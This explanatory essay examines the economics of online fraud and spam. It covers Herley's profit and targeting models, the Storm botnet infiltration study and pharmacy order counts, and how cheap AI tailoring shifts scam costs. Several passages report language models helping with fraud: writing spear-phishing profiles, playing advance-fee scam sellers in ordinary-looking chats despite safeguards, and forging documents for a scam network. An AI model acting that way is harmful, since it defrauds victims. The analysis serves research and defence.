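# How cheap personalization by AI changes the profits of mass deception

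## Reach, tailoring and the arithmetic of a deceptive campaign

Online fraud uses deceptive messages, profiles or websites to take money from people. One common form is phishing, which uses deceptive messages to seek credentials, money or access to a computer system. Spear phishing tailors these messages to the recipient. In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays up front for something that never arrives. In romance-baiting, the scammer builds emotional trust over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

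A mass attack is a deceptive campaign whose cost hardly grows with the number of people it reaches, while a targeted attack requires separate effort for each person. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made this distinction in 2010 in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Personalization, or tailoring, means fitting a message or a conversation to what the attacker knows about one person, and it used to take hours of human work. As a result, attackers could reach many people or tailor the attack to each one, but almost never both, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues describe in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025).

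Language models have cut the price of that work. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write responses to its input. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or an email account, to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Companies charge for these models by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word.

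Two invented campaigns show the choice scammers faced before AI between reaching many people and tailoring the message to each. In the generic campaign, a scammer sends one message about an unclaimed payment to a million people, and fifty pay. In the researched campaign, a scammer picks a hundred owners of small firms, spends about half an hour researching each, and writes to them about their own businesses. Two of them pay, but each pays far more than a victim of the generic campaign.

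### Five stages, and who does the work

Both campaigns pass through the same five stages: choosing targets, first contact, conversation, extraction of money, and cash-out, which means moving the money to where the attacker can keep and spend it. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) instead has a "ping" (cold outreach), a "zing" (stirring up enthusiasm or panic) and a "sting" (taking money or information). *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) uses six stages, including falsification, evasion and scaling, to identify what advice a criminal might seek at each point. Neither scheme has a separate stage for cash-out, but a profit calculation needs one because money that the bank claws back is not income.

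An AI agent can do much of the work of choosing targets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built one that searched the web for each person in their experiment, typically read two to five sources and wrote a profile. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, although participants had already told the researchers their affiliation and field, which made the right person easier to find. Even a good profile doesn't show whether its subject would pay, and an attacker often learns that only by trying.

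At first contact, a model can write the message, but the attacker still has to deliver it. Spam filters block domains that send too much mail, so Heiding and colleagues budgeted about a dollar for a new domain for every hundred emails. On dating sites and social media, the attacker needs accounts that look real. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists access to delivery infrastructure among the remaining constraints on automated fraud.

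Most of the human labour goes into conversation. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 personnel, 87% of the staff did nothing but make contact and build trust, largely from scripts. Language models can do this text work cheaply. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten models play the seller in an advance-fee scam in which the furniture is free and the buyer pays for delivery. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying in advance, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. This is good evidence of what such a conversation costs, but the buyers were also models, designed to be persuadable, so it is poor evidence of how often a real person would fall for the scam.

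Safeguards seem to block requests for advice on fraud more reliably than they stop models from carrying it out. When Mai and colleagues asked fourteen models for help with fraud and identity theft, without advanced methods of getting round the safeguards, 88.5% of the answers were refusals or generic information. Squire asked ten models to play the seller in a short chat about patio furniture, in which each message looks ordinary, and eight of them did so almost every time.

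How much of the work of extracting money a model can take over seems to depend on the sum. In Squire's scam, the fee was at most $70, and the scammer only had to give the buyer a payment address. In romance-baiting, losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that junior workers in these scams always hand the victim over to senior specialists, whose work was too critical to risk automating. Models do assist at this stage. The Cambodian network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) used ChatGPT to forge documents, make fake trading screens, and translate and write messages. People still ran the network, and they used some of its accounts to keep records of workers' debts and fines.

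Cash-out has changed least. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief needs a money mule, someone who receives stolen money in their bank account and passes it on in a form that nobody can recall. Herley points out in a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, that a mule can be used only once or twice before transfers begin to bounce, and that the supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limits the business of stealing passwords. A model could write the advertisement that recruits a mule, but somebody must still own the account. Squire's experiment did not include moving money or setting up the marketplace accounts and listings that a real version of the scam would need.

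### The profit formula

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, gives the expected return from attacking everyone in a population. With a fixed cost subtracted, it becomes the profit of a campaign:

**Profit = N[dG − (1 − d)C] − F**

N is the number of people attacked. The density d is the share of the population who are viable targets, meaning people who would yield money if attacked. Under Herley's definition, an attack fails if the attacker steals a banking password but cannot move money out for good. Each viable target brings in a net gain G, the payment minus the cost of attacking that person. Each of the others, a share of 1 − d, yields nothing and costs C to attack.

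F is the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once however many people the campaign reaches. Herley's expression has no such term, but a simple model by Carlini and colleagues subtracts the cost of developing an attack. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of building their automated phishing tool at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time.

C has two parts. The contact cost covers preparing and delivering the first message to one person. The follow-up cost covers dealing with one person after they reply. Since most people never reply, C includes the follow-up cost averaged over everyone who does not pay.

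| | Generic campaign | Researched campaign |
|---|---|---|
| People attacked (N) | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Density of viable targets (d) | 0.00005 (50 people) | 0.02 (2 people) |
| Net gain from one who pays (G) | $400 | $5,000 |
| Contact cost | $0.01 | $20 |
| Follow-up cost, averaged | $0.005 | $20 |
| Cost of one who yields nothing (C) | $0.015 | $40 |
| Fixed cost (F) | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| **Profit** | **about $3,000** | **$5,080** |

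Two of these figures are based on measurements. The one-cent contact cost is Heiding and colleagues' estimate for sending an email. The $20 is the average American wage for 34 minutes, which is how long they needed, averaged over four people, to research a target and write the email by hand. The other figures are invented. In the generic campaign, one non-payer in a thousand replies and takes up $5 of somebody's time; in the researched campaign, one in five replies and takes up $100.

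The generic campaign earns 50 × $400 = $20,000. It loses $0.015 on each of the other 999,950 people, or about $15,000, and has $2,000 in fixed costs, so its profit is about $3,000. The researched campaign earns 2 × $5,000 = $10,000. It loses 98 × $40 = $3,920 on the people who do not pay and has $1,000 in fixed costs, so its profit is $5,080.

Both scammers would lose money if they researched ordinary people by hand. Suppose the careful scammer spends $40 each on a hundred people with $400 to lose, and two of them pay. The campaign takes in $800, spends $4,000 on research and $1,000 on fixed costs, and loses $4,200. Now suppose the mass mailer researches all million recipients by hand, and 20,000 of them pay as a result instead of fifty. The campaign takes in about $8 million, but the research costs $40 million. At these prices, no plausible gain in persuasion would cover the cost of the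 labour.

The density of viable targets depends on the attack as well as the population. A better message can turn someone who would have ignored the campaign into a viable target. Defenders can lower the density with decoys, fake victims who answer scammers but never pay.

Density and C also depend on whether the people counted as attacked are everyone who received a message or only those who replied. Herley's account of the Nigerian email scam counts only those who replied, because the opening email costs almost nothing and the expensive work begins with a reply. Counted that way, the generic campaign attacks about 1,050 people, of whom 50 pay. The profit is the same, but density rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 21, C becomes the full $5 cost of a conversation, and the cost of sending a million emails moves into F.

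### What the measurements measure

Most measurements of AI and fraud capture one piece of this calculation, and it is easy to take the piece for the whole.

The most striking numbers are for contact cost. Heiding and colleagues' tool did the 34 minutes of research and writing for about four cents, or five with the cost of sending. If the researched campaign used it, C would fall only from $40 to $20.05, because the conversations would cost as much as before. G would rise by almost $20, since the two people who pay would also cost less to approach. Profit would rise from $5,080 to $7,075, a useful gain but proportionally far smaller than the five-hundredfold fall in the price of the email. A scammer who had to build the tool for $16,120 and used it on only these hundred people would lose $9,045.

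To bring C down to cents, the attacker has to automate the follow-up as well. This seems possible for a short scam, since the median conversation that ended in payment in Squire's data took three turns. Romance-baiting takes weeks or months, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through its developer interface. Those interviews ended in 2025, and model prices have been falling, but the saving still depends on what the attacker was paying for labour, which in some cases was almost nothing.

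Tailoring also comes in degrees. Heiding and colleagues distinguish messages with little or no personalization, messages based on where and what a person studies or works, and messages that draw on someone's latest projects, interests and collaborators. The middle degree often amounts to tailoring a message to a group rather than to one person. In their experiment, the human experts wrote a single email about an interdisciplinary research project and sent it to all 25 people in their group. If such an email takes half an hour to write, that is little more than a minute per recipient. Heiding and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to large and varied audiences. But attackers could already cheaply write fairly specific messages for recognisable groups, such as the students of one university or the customers of one bank, so individual tailoring has to outperform both group tailoring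 and a crude message sent to everyone.

The click rate is the share of recipients who open a link, while the conversion rate is the share of messages sent that end in a payment or an infection. Profit depends on the conversion rate, but experimenters usually measure clicks because they cannot steal from their participants. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many clicks turn into money, so they borrowed figures from legitimate online marketing. These put the share at 0.6% at the low end, 2.35% at the median and 7.9% at the high end. If half of all recipients click, the low figure gives one payment for every 333 people contacted and the high figure one for every 25. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into revenue, and they say that their profit estimates are probably too high as a result.

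Cheap tailoring is certain to lower the contact part of C and may lower the follow-up part. It may also raise d if people believe messages that seem written for them. However, average G may fall if attackers can afford to approach poorer targets, and the tools add to F.

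## What untailored spam earned, measured from inside a botnet

The arithmetic for the generic campaign assumed that one recipient in 20,000 would pay, but real figures are scarce. Outsiders can find out what spammers charge to send mail and what the advertised goods cost. The conversion rate is harder to find out, because it depends on how hundreds of millions of people treat an unwanted email, and spammers do not publish accounts. People relied on guesses instead, such as an IBM employee's claim, quoted in the press in early 2008, that spam from a single network earned "millions and millions of dollars every day".

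Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured the rate by getting inside that network and diverting some of its mail.

### Diverting Storm's mail

The network, called Storm, was a botnet, a large set of computers infected with malicious software and controlled remotely by an owner. A very small number of master servers sent orders through proxy machines to worker machines, which sent the spam and returned reports through the proxies. A newly infected computer became a proxy if other machines on the internet could reach it, and a worker otherwise. The researchers therefore let Storm infect computers they controlled, which gave them eight proxies.

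When a worker requested a job, it received a message template, a list of email addresses and lists of items to fill in the template, including web links. The researchers' software replaced Storm's links with links to their own websites as the jobs passed through their proxies. It also added test email accounts to the address lists so the researchers could see which messages the filters caught. Over the whole experiment, 75,869 workers connected to the eight proxies. The researchers estimated that they were handling about 1.5% of Storm.

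The researchers built two kinds of site. One was a near-exact copy of an online pharmacy that Storm was advertising. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but the checkout button returned an error, and the researchers counted each click on it as a purchase. The other copied the e-card trick that Storm used to spread. The email told recipients that a friend had sent them a postcard or a joke, and the site offered a program for viewing it. Storm's program infected the computer, but the researchers substituted a harmless one that sent one signal to their server and then closed. They argued that the experiment could only reduce harm, since the same machines would have sent the same spam to the same people anyway.

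Many visitors were crawlers, programs that security companies and researchers use to follow the links in spam automatically. At the pharmacy site, crawlers made up about a tenth of the internet addresses that visited but sent 87% of the requests for anything other than images. The study's researchers identified crawlers by their behavior and left them out of the counts.

### From sending to sale

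The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008. Of the two e-card campaigns, the one with a postcard theme lasted a week and the one for April Fools' Day lasted three days.

| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails assigned to workers | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
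| Purchases attempted, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| **Conversion rate** | **1 in 12.4 million** | **1 in 265,000** | **1 in 178,000** |

About three quarters of the emails in each campaign never reached a mail server that would accept them. Some addresses did not exist, and some servers refused mail from blacklisted machines. The researchers watched one blacklist for two weeks and found 81% of the workers that reported back on it, most of them listed before they had received their instructions.

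The steepest drop came next, when only one in about 7,900 of the pharmacy emails that a server accepted led to a visit. Kanich and colleagues could not separate the effect of filters from that of people ignoring emails they saw, because they had no count of messages reaching inboxes across all providers. Their test accounts give some idea of how much the filters blocked. Gmail put about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy emails into the inbox, Yahoo about 2, and Hotmail none. The commercial filter at the researchers' own department, which they had set to be slightly more permissive than usual, let through 131 in every 100,000.

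If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, about 24,000 pharmacy emails would have reached an inbox, and almost half of them would have had to get a click to produce the 10,522 visits. That is hard to believe, so most of the visitors probably had weaker filters or none at all. At the department's rate, about 455,000 emails would have reached an inbox and 2.3% would have produced a visit. These rough estimates suggest that the one-in-12.4-million rate is so low in large part because of filtering, and that it is a poor guide to how people respond to messages they see.

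The e-card campaigns did better than the pharmacy campaign mostly because of what visitors did after clicking. Per email sent, the e-cards drew only about one and a half to two times as many visits, but one e-card visitor in 12 ran the program, while one pharmacy visitor in 376 tried to buy something. The e-cards' conversion rates per email were therefore 47 to 70 times as high. The obvious explanation is price, since a pharmacy order cost about $100 and the e-card appeared to be free.

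Storm varied its messages at random to get past filters, but apart from the email address, nothing in the text depended on the recipient. The experiment therefore gives a baseline yield for untailored mass spam. Without a comparison group, it doesn't show how much a better message would have gained by persuading more readers or getting past more filters.

### Revenue against the price of sending

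The 28 orders would have totaled $2,731.88, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. That is $7.86 per million emails, or less than a thousandth of a cent each. Heiding and colleagues' tool researches and writes an email for four cents, about 5,000 times what one of these emails would have brought in.

The estimated conversion rate is uncertain because it rests on so few sales. If the purchases were independent, chance alone leaves the true rate anywhere between about 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 million. The researchers also could not check whether the buyers would have completed payment or whether their cards were valid. Scaling up from 1.5% of the botnet, they estimated that Storm's pharmacy spam earned roughly $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active, and about $3.5 million a year if the campaign ran all year. They called that last assumption dangerous and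 strongly warned other researchers against applying their conversion rates to other settings. Even allowing for large errors, the estimated revenue is far below millions of dollars a day.

Kanich and colleagues compared the pharmacy campaign's revenue with the price of hiring someone else to send spam, which press reports put at a little under $80 per million emails. At that price, delivering the campaign's emails would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times what it took in. One sale required about 12.4 million emails, so a customer of a spam service would have paid close to $1,000 to get an order worth less than $100. Spammers usually worked on commission for a pharmacy business that kept about half of each sale, which would have left the sender just under $4 per million emails. The researchers concluded that hired delivery would have to be twenty times cheaper to make sense.

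According to industry estimates the researchers cite, posting a million pieces of paper junk mail might cost $250,000 and bring in 21,500 responses, at about $12 each. The letters cost about 3,000 times as much to send as the same number of spam emails, yet far less per response.

Storm nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam, which the researchers took as a sign that it was profitable. They suggested that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves and so did not pay the market price. Some evidence for this came from the e-card campaigns, which only the botnet's owners had a reason to run because those campaigns recruited new machines. The pharmacy campaign had an almost identical mix of target addresses, and both kinds of campaign used addresses that Storm had collected from the hard drives of infected computers. Smaller campaigns on the same botnet showed neither pattern, which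 suggests that they were run for paying customers.

A spammer who runs their own botnet moves nearly all of the expense from C, the cost per message, to F, the fixed cost. Sending one more email costs almost nothing, but the researchers guessed that building and maintaining the botnet would take two or three good programmers. A spammer who hires someone else to deliver the email pays C on every message and loses money on each. This would have limited the business to teams that could do everything themselves, with margins so thin that even a modest new defence would hurt them.

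The argument is plausible but not conclusive. The $80 price came from press coverage, and a botnet with spare capacity might have charged regular customers much less. People also persist in businesses that lose money, particularly when new entrants keep replacing those who give up. The experiment did not count repeat orders, which would raise the value of each customer.

Email advertising seems to have become less economical after 2008. At $80 per million emails, each visit to the pharmacy site that year would have cost about $2.60. By 2012 the security company Kaspersky estimated that a click from spam cost $4.45, against about ten cents for one from a Facebook advertisement, according to Fortune's *why email spam is on the decline* (2013). The two spam figures come from different methods, so the rise is only suggestive. Kaspersky also found that spam had fallen to 72.1% of all email, its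 lowest share in five years, and that sellers of fake luxury goods and similar products were moving to social networks. Filters, prices and places to advertise have all changed since 2008, so $7.86 per million emails is not a reliable estimate of what spam earns today.

### Counting orders from the outside

The botnet experiment recorded 28 orders from one seller's advertising through one botnet. *Show Me the Money* (Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) found a way to count orders for whole businesses. Most spam of this kind advertises for an affiliate program, a company that supplies the web shop, takes payment and ships the goods. Independent advertisers, called affiliates, bring in customers for a commission of 30 to 50%. Payment was a bottleneck in this arrangement. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced 95% of spam-advertised drugs, replicas and software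 to merchant services from a handful of banks.

The method relies on order numbers. If a shop numbers its orders in sequence, a researcher who buys something on Monday and again on Friday can subtract one number from the other to learn how many orders came in between. The team placed 202 orders with seven pharmacy programs and three sellers of counterfeit software, and collected 122 more order numbers from a forum where affiliates complained about late payment. To check that the numbers were sequential, they placed two orders within a few seconds of each other. Nearly all of the programs gave consecutive numbers, and one used numbers that went up by two.

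In early 2011 the seven pharmacy programs together received over 82,000 orders a month, and the software sellers over 37,000. These are upper limits, because a shop issues the order number before the bank approves the card. Visa had reported that banks declined 14% of purchases made without the card present.

To convert orders into revenue, the researchers needed an average price. Their preferred estimate assumed that customers chose products in the same proportions as at EvaPharmacy, a large program, and always bought the smallest pack. Using that price, they estimated revenue of about $2.4 million a month for EvaPharmacy and about $5.9 million for the seven pharmacy programs together. Simpler price assumptions put the total as low as $3.9 million or as high as $8.4 million.

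The researchers checked one program, Rx-Promotion, against its leaked accounts, which showed sales of $609,000 over 27 days in 2010. Dividing that by the researchers' count of orders gives $58 per order, close to their estimate of $57. They acknowledge that the match is partly luck, since they ignored declined cards and larger purchases, which have opposite effects on the estimate. Still, the match makes an error of ten times or more unlikely. After refunds, processing fees and commissions to affiliates, the program had about $270,000 left, or 44% of sales, from which it still had to buy and ship the drugs.

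These totals make some earlier claims look very doubtful. In a 2004 poll, 13% of respondents in six countries said they had bought drugs advertised in spam, which would imply more than 30 million customers in the United States alone. The seven programs received about a million orders a year worldwide. However, the totals can't be used to make a second estimate of revenue per email, because nobody knows how many emails were sent to generate them and some customers arrived through search engines.

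The study also gives the best picture of who was buying what. EvaPharmacy kept its product images on hacked servers, and the owner of one of them shared five days of its logs. The researchers could identify the product a visitor had added to the cart by the order in which the browser requested images. Male-enhancement drugs led, as expected, but 38% of the items were other products, including antibiotics, asthma and schizophrenia medicines, and a leukemia drug. American customers chose medicines other than lifestyle drugs 33% of the time, compared with 8% for Canadians and Western Europeans. The researchers suspected that some Americans without adequate insurance were using these shops to get ordinary treatment.

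Such people were shopping, so pharmacy spam is limited evidence about fraud. They knew what they wanted and roughly what it should cost, and a satisfied customer might return. A fraudster has to make the victim believe something false, which could make payment rarer, but the fraudster can also take far more than the price of a packet of pills. Both d and G in the profit formula would therefore be different, and we can't tell from the pharmacy data by how much. The e-card campaigns are closer to fraud because they depended on a lie, but they yielded infected computers, and the study did not estimate what one was worth.

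### What spam cost everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, which they describe as more conservative than the $50 billion that other authors often cite. Using the work of the researchers who had infiltrated and monitored spam operations, they estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised grossed about $200 million a year worldwide. Spam thus cost society around $100 for every dollar it earned them.

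The ratio is rough. It compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so including costs in other countries would raise it. The revenue figure comes from the same line of research as the order counts, so it can't independently confirm them. Gross revenue is also larger than profit. In the leaked accounts, more than half of one program's sales went to refunds, fees and commissions, before the cost of the drugs.

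Even so, the gap is so wide that large errors would not close it. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) divide by spammers' profit instead of revenue and also arrive at $100 to $1. They compare spam with other activities that harm bystanders, and estimate that its ratio is at least 100 times that of pollution from cars and three times that of car theft.

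## Two models of why most people were never targeted

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet. Many neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims of online crime each year. Almost everybody received spam, but very few ever dealt with an attacker who had studied them personally.

Most people were never targeted partly because there are far fewer attackers than users. Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. The rest of his explanation concerns cost. In his 2010 model, an attacker who pays separately for each person he targets has to find unusually valuable victims. In his 2012 model, the attacker can't tell in advance who will pay, so he passes over most of the people who would have paid.

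### Paying for each person

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* models mass and targeted attacks. Doubling the number of people attacked doubles the income from both, but it also doubles the costs of a targeted attack. Only the mass attacker therefore makes more profit per person as the attack grows.

Herley illustrates the gap with the Storm pharmacy campaign, which sent about 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800 in orders. If the campaign just broke even, it also cost $2,800. A targeted attacker with the same budget, spending an hour of minimum-wage work on each person, could reach 386 people. The mass attacker reaches about 900,000 times as many.

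The targeted attacker has to make up the difference with a higher conversion rate, more money from each victim, or both:

**(how many times higher the conversion rate) × (how many times larger the gain per victim) ≥ (how many times fewer people reached)**

If a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people as a targeted attacker, but each targeted victim yields 1,000 times as much money, the targeted attacker's conversion rate needs to be only ten times as high to bring in the same total.

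Herley doubted that a better conversion rate could close the gap by itself. He cited an experiment in which generic phishing emails succeeded 16% of the time and tailored ones 72%, or 4.5 times as often. Mass attackers also drive down the value of whatever they steal by flooding the market with it. A targeted attacker going after the same passwords or infected computers would see prices fall while labour costs stayed the same.

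Someone who writes to 386 people individually might beat Storm's conversion rate by far more than the four and a half times seen in the experiment, because Storm's rate was so low. Its pharmacy emails led to one order per 12.4 million sent, compared with a 16% success rate for the experiment's generic emails. If only four of the 386 people paid about $700 each, that would match the Storm campaign's income. Herley acknowledges that mass conversion rates this low leave room for a targeted attacker to compete, although he thinks it would be hard.

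Mass attackers could not afford to tailor their messages either. Each pharmacy email brought in about $0.000008, so a conversion rate four and a half times as high would have added less than $0.00003 per email. Any human effort costs more than that. Florêncio and Herley make the same point about passwords in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

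The targeted attacker's best remaining option is to pick richer victims. This works only if money is concentrated in few hands, because otherwise nobody is worth much more than average. The attacker must also be able to see who has the money, or they can do no better than choose at random.

Wealth is concentrated. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth. The average here is the mean, which a few very large fortunes pull up. If 98 people have $50,000 each and two have $10 million each, the mean is $249,000, and only the two millionaires have more than that. An attacker who could steal everything a victim owned, but had time for only two people, would do best to ignore the other 98, because the millionaires would yield about 40 times as much as two people of average wealth.

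The 2% figure seems low, but the argument would also work with a higher one. If 10% of people had above-average wealth, a targeted attacker would still ignore the other 90%. Herley said that "most users never see most attacks" in the talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

A bigger difficulty is that attackers can't easily see who is a viable target. Wealth is only a stand-in for the money an attacker could extract, and Herley (2012) warns against confusing the two. Anyone can look up the world's richest people, but attacking them is not a sure way to get rich. A viable target must also believe the story and be able to send the money irreversibly, and outsiders can see very little of this.

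### The density at which attacking everyone pays

The simplest response to not knowing who will pay is to attack everybody. Without fixed costs, the profit formula gives a return per person of dG − (1 − d)C, the gains from viable targets minus the cost of failures. This is positive when dG is greater than C − dC, which rearranges to:

**d > C / (G + C)**

Herley notes that if one person in a hundred is viable, an attack is profitable only when the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. If failures cost nothing, which is nearly true of spam, a single viable target makes the attack profitable.

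In the invented generic campaign, C is $0.015 and G is $400, so the density has to exceed about 1 in 26,700 for the campaign to be profitable. The assumed density of 1 in 20,000 is high enough. Researching the same kind of people by hand raises C to $40 and cuts G to $360. One person in ten would then have to pay, but only one in fifty did.

The attacker has to choose people who are more likely than average to pay, because a random sample has the same density of people who would pay as the whole population.

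### Choosing whom to attack

In Herley's 2012 model, the attacker scores each person on whatever is observable, such as where they live, their job or whether they have fallen for a scam before, and attacks everyone whose score is above a cutoff. A high cutoff selects only the most promising people. Lowering the cutoff adds more viable targets, but also more people who will yield nothing.

Statisticians draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The vertical axis is the true positive rate, tp, which is the share of viable targets the attacker goes after. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate, fp, which is the share of everyone else the attacker goes after. As the cutoff falls, the attacker moves along the curve from the bottom left corner, where nobody is attacked, to the top right, where everybody is. The curve is steep at first, because the attacker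 starts with the best prospects, and then flattens.

The return from a campaign is now:

**Return = N[d · tp · G − (1 − d) · fp · C]**

Suppose the attacker lowers the cutoff slightly. This adds some viable targets, worth d · G for each unit of increase in tp, and some other people, costing (1 − d) · C for each unit of increase in fp. Lowering the cutoff is worthwhile until the extra cost equals the extra gain. At that point the slope of the curve is:

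**slope = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)**

When viable targets are rare or failures are expensive, the required slope is high, and the curve is that steep only near its bottom left corner. The attacker should then pursue only the most promising people and leave many viable targets alone.

Herley's main example is an attacker who, given one viable target and one other person at random, would score the viable target higher 90% of the time. He assumes that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same spread but a higher average for viable targets. Reproducing his results requires the two averages to be 1.81 standard deviations apart. The paper prints 1.18, apparently with two digits swapped, but an attacker with that gap would be right only about 80% of the time.

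Suppose G is nine times C. If one person in ten is viable, attacking everyone breaks even, and the slope at the most profitable point is (0.9/0.1) × (1/9) = 1. The attacker then goes after 81.8% of viable targets and 18.2% of everyone else. If one person in a hundred is viable, the slope is (0.99/0.01) × (1/9) = 11, and the attacker goes after 34% of viable targets and 1.3% of everyone else.

Herley then divides the viable targets in that second population into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different scam. For any one scam, only one person in 2,000 is viable, and the slope rises to about 220. An attacker who runs all 20 scams still attacks only 1.96% of the viable targets. The last three rows below apply the same curve to a population of 10,000.

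| | 1 in 10 viable | 1 in 100 viable | 1 in 100 viable, split into 20 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the best point | 1 | 11 | about 220 |
| Share of viable targets attacked | 81.8% | 34% | 1.96% |
| Viable targets attacked | 818 | 34 | 2 |
| Attacks on other people | 1,638 | 129 | about 10 |
| Profit, as a multiple of C | about 5,700 | about 180 | about 7 |

When density falls by a factor of 10, the number of victims falls by a factor of more than 20, because there are fewer vulnerable people and the attacker finds a smaller share of them. Splitting the vulnerable people into 20 kinds cuts the number of victims by another factor of 17, although just as many people are vulnerable. In Herley's extreme case, there are 10,000 different attacks, and each would work on a different 1 in 10,000 people. Everyone is vulnerable to one of the attacks, but with G at 20 times C and the same scoring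 ability, an attacker who maximizes profit victimizes fewer than 1% of people.

The result for 20 kinds of victim assumes that each scam needs its own campaign and that a failure costs the same in every campaign. A scammer who could change the story halfway through a conversation would not face 20 separate populations. The example also assumes that the attacker is equally good at spotting every kind of victim, which is probably generous.

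### Limited budgets and few examples

The best point on the curve is best on average over many attacks, but an attacker may run out of money first. Herley's example has a G of 1,000 times C and one viable target in 10,000 people. He gives each attack a one in a thousand chance of success, so the chance of no success in 1,000 attempts is 37%. At $20 per attempt, those failures would leave the attacker $20,000 down, and even a success on the next attempt would not bring an overall profit. An attacker who started with $10,000 would have about a three in five chance of spending it all without finding a victim.

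These figures overstate the attacker's risk, because one in a thousand is the chance of success with the least promising person worth attacking, and the others above the cutoff are better prospects. In the first column of the table, a third of those attacked pay, although the least promising of them have only a one in ten chance of paying. With the same scoring ability, the attacker in the budget example would find a victim about once in 410 attempts, and would spend the $10,000 without success about 30% of the time. That is still a serious risk for someone with no other money, and a reason to attack only the very best prospects.

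Herley later used the budget limit to work out how good the attacker's information must be. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find characteristics that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, he cites figures that a mammogram is positive in about 94% of women with cancer and 6.5% of women without it, a ratio of about 14. Doctors could raise that ratio by counting only the clearest scans as positive, but they would miss more cancers. The attacker faces the same trade-off, and with the scoring ability in Herley's main example, a ratio of 500 would leave only about 1% of viable targets worth attacking.

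More accurate scoring would make many more viable targets worth attacking. Suppose one person in 100,000 is viable in a population of 200 million, and G is 100 times C. An attacker who ranks pairs correctly 90% of the time should go after about four of the 2,000 viable targets. That number rises to about 70 at 95% accuracy and about 640 at 99%.

But learning to score people accurately requires examples. Herley suggests that reaching 99% might take hundreds of known victims, and an attacker who finds four at a time will collect them slowly. Criminals also have reason to keep their data from competitors, whereas doctors and engineers can pool theirs to improve their tests. So attackers can learn to recognise victims most easily where victims are common and the skill is least needed. The problem is less severe when good evidence comes from elsewhere. Herley mentions that people who have lost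 money to a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a follow-up scam that offers to recover it, so a list of past victims could replace a lot of trial and error.

The model also assumes that the attacker knows d and the ratio of G to C. Published estimates of how many people fall for an attack are often little better than guesses, so the attacker has to learn by trying. Wrong estimates can be very expensive. In Herley's example, an attacker believes that one person in 1,000 is viable, that G is 100 times C, and that their scoring is 99% accurate, but the true figures are one in 10,000, 20 times and 90%. The gains from successful attacks would be almost 7,000 times smaller than expected, even if the attacker switched to the best strategy for the true figures. An attacker who kept the original cutoff would also waste money on people who would never pay.

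### The far-fetched email as a filter

Herley's 2012 paper is titled "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" In one online collection of these scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Nigeria had become so closely linked with fraud that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". Scammers who invent a dead official and a secret deposit box could easily claim to be in another country, such as Switzerland.

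Herley argues that scammers want most people to ignore the email, because the labor-intensive work begins only when someone replies. They want to avoid people who reply, believe the story for a while and then back out. Scammers can't see who is gullible, so they write something so implausible that only the most gullible will answer. The email therefore selects targets in place of the score, and its absurdity sets a high cutoff.

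In an invented example, a million far-fetched emails bring 100 replies and 10 payments, while a million believable ones bring 2,000 replies and 20 payments. Each payment is worth $1,500 after costs, and each exchange that ends without payment takes $50 of labor. The far-fetched emails bring in $15,000 and lose $4,500 on the 90 people who reply but don't pay, for a profit of $10,500. The believable emails bring in $30,000 but lose $99,000 on the 1,980 people who don't pay, for a net loss of $69,000.

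Herley shows that far-fetched emails could be profitable, but he did not send two versions and compare the results, or ask scammers why they wrote as they did. Scammers might have arrived at the same emails without deliberately screening recipients, by copying a formula that once worked or by keeping the emails that made money without knowing why.

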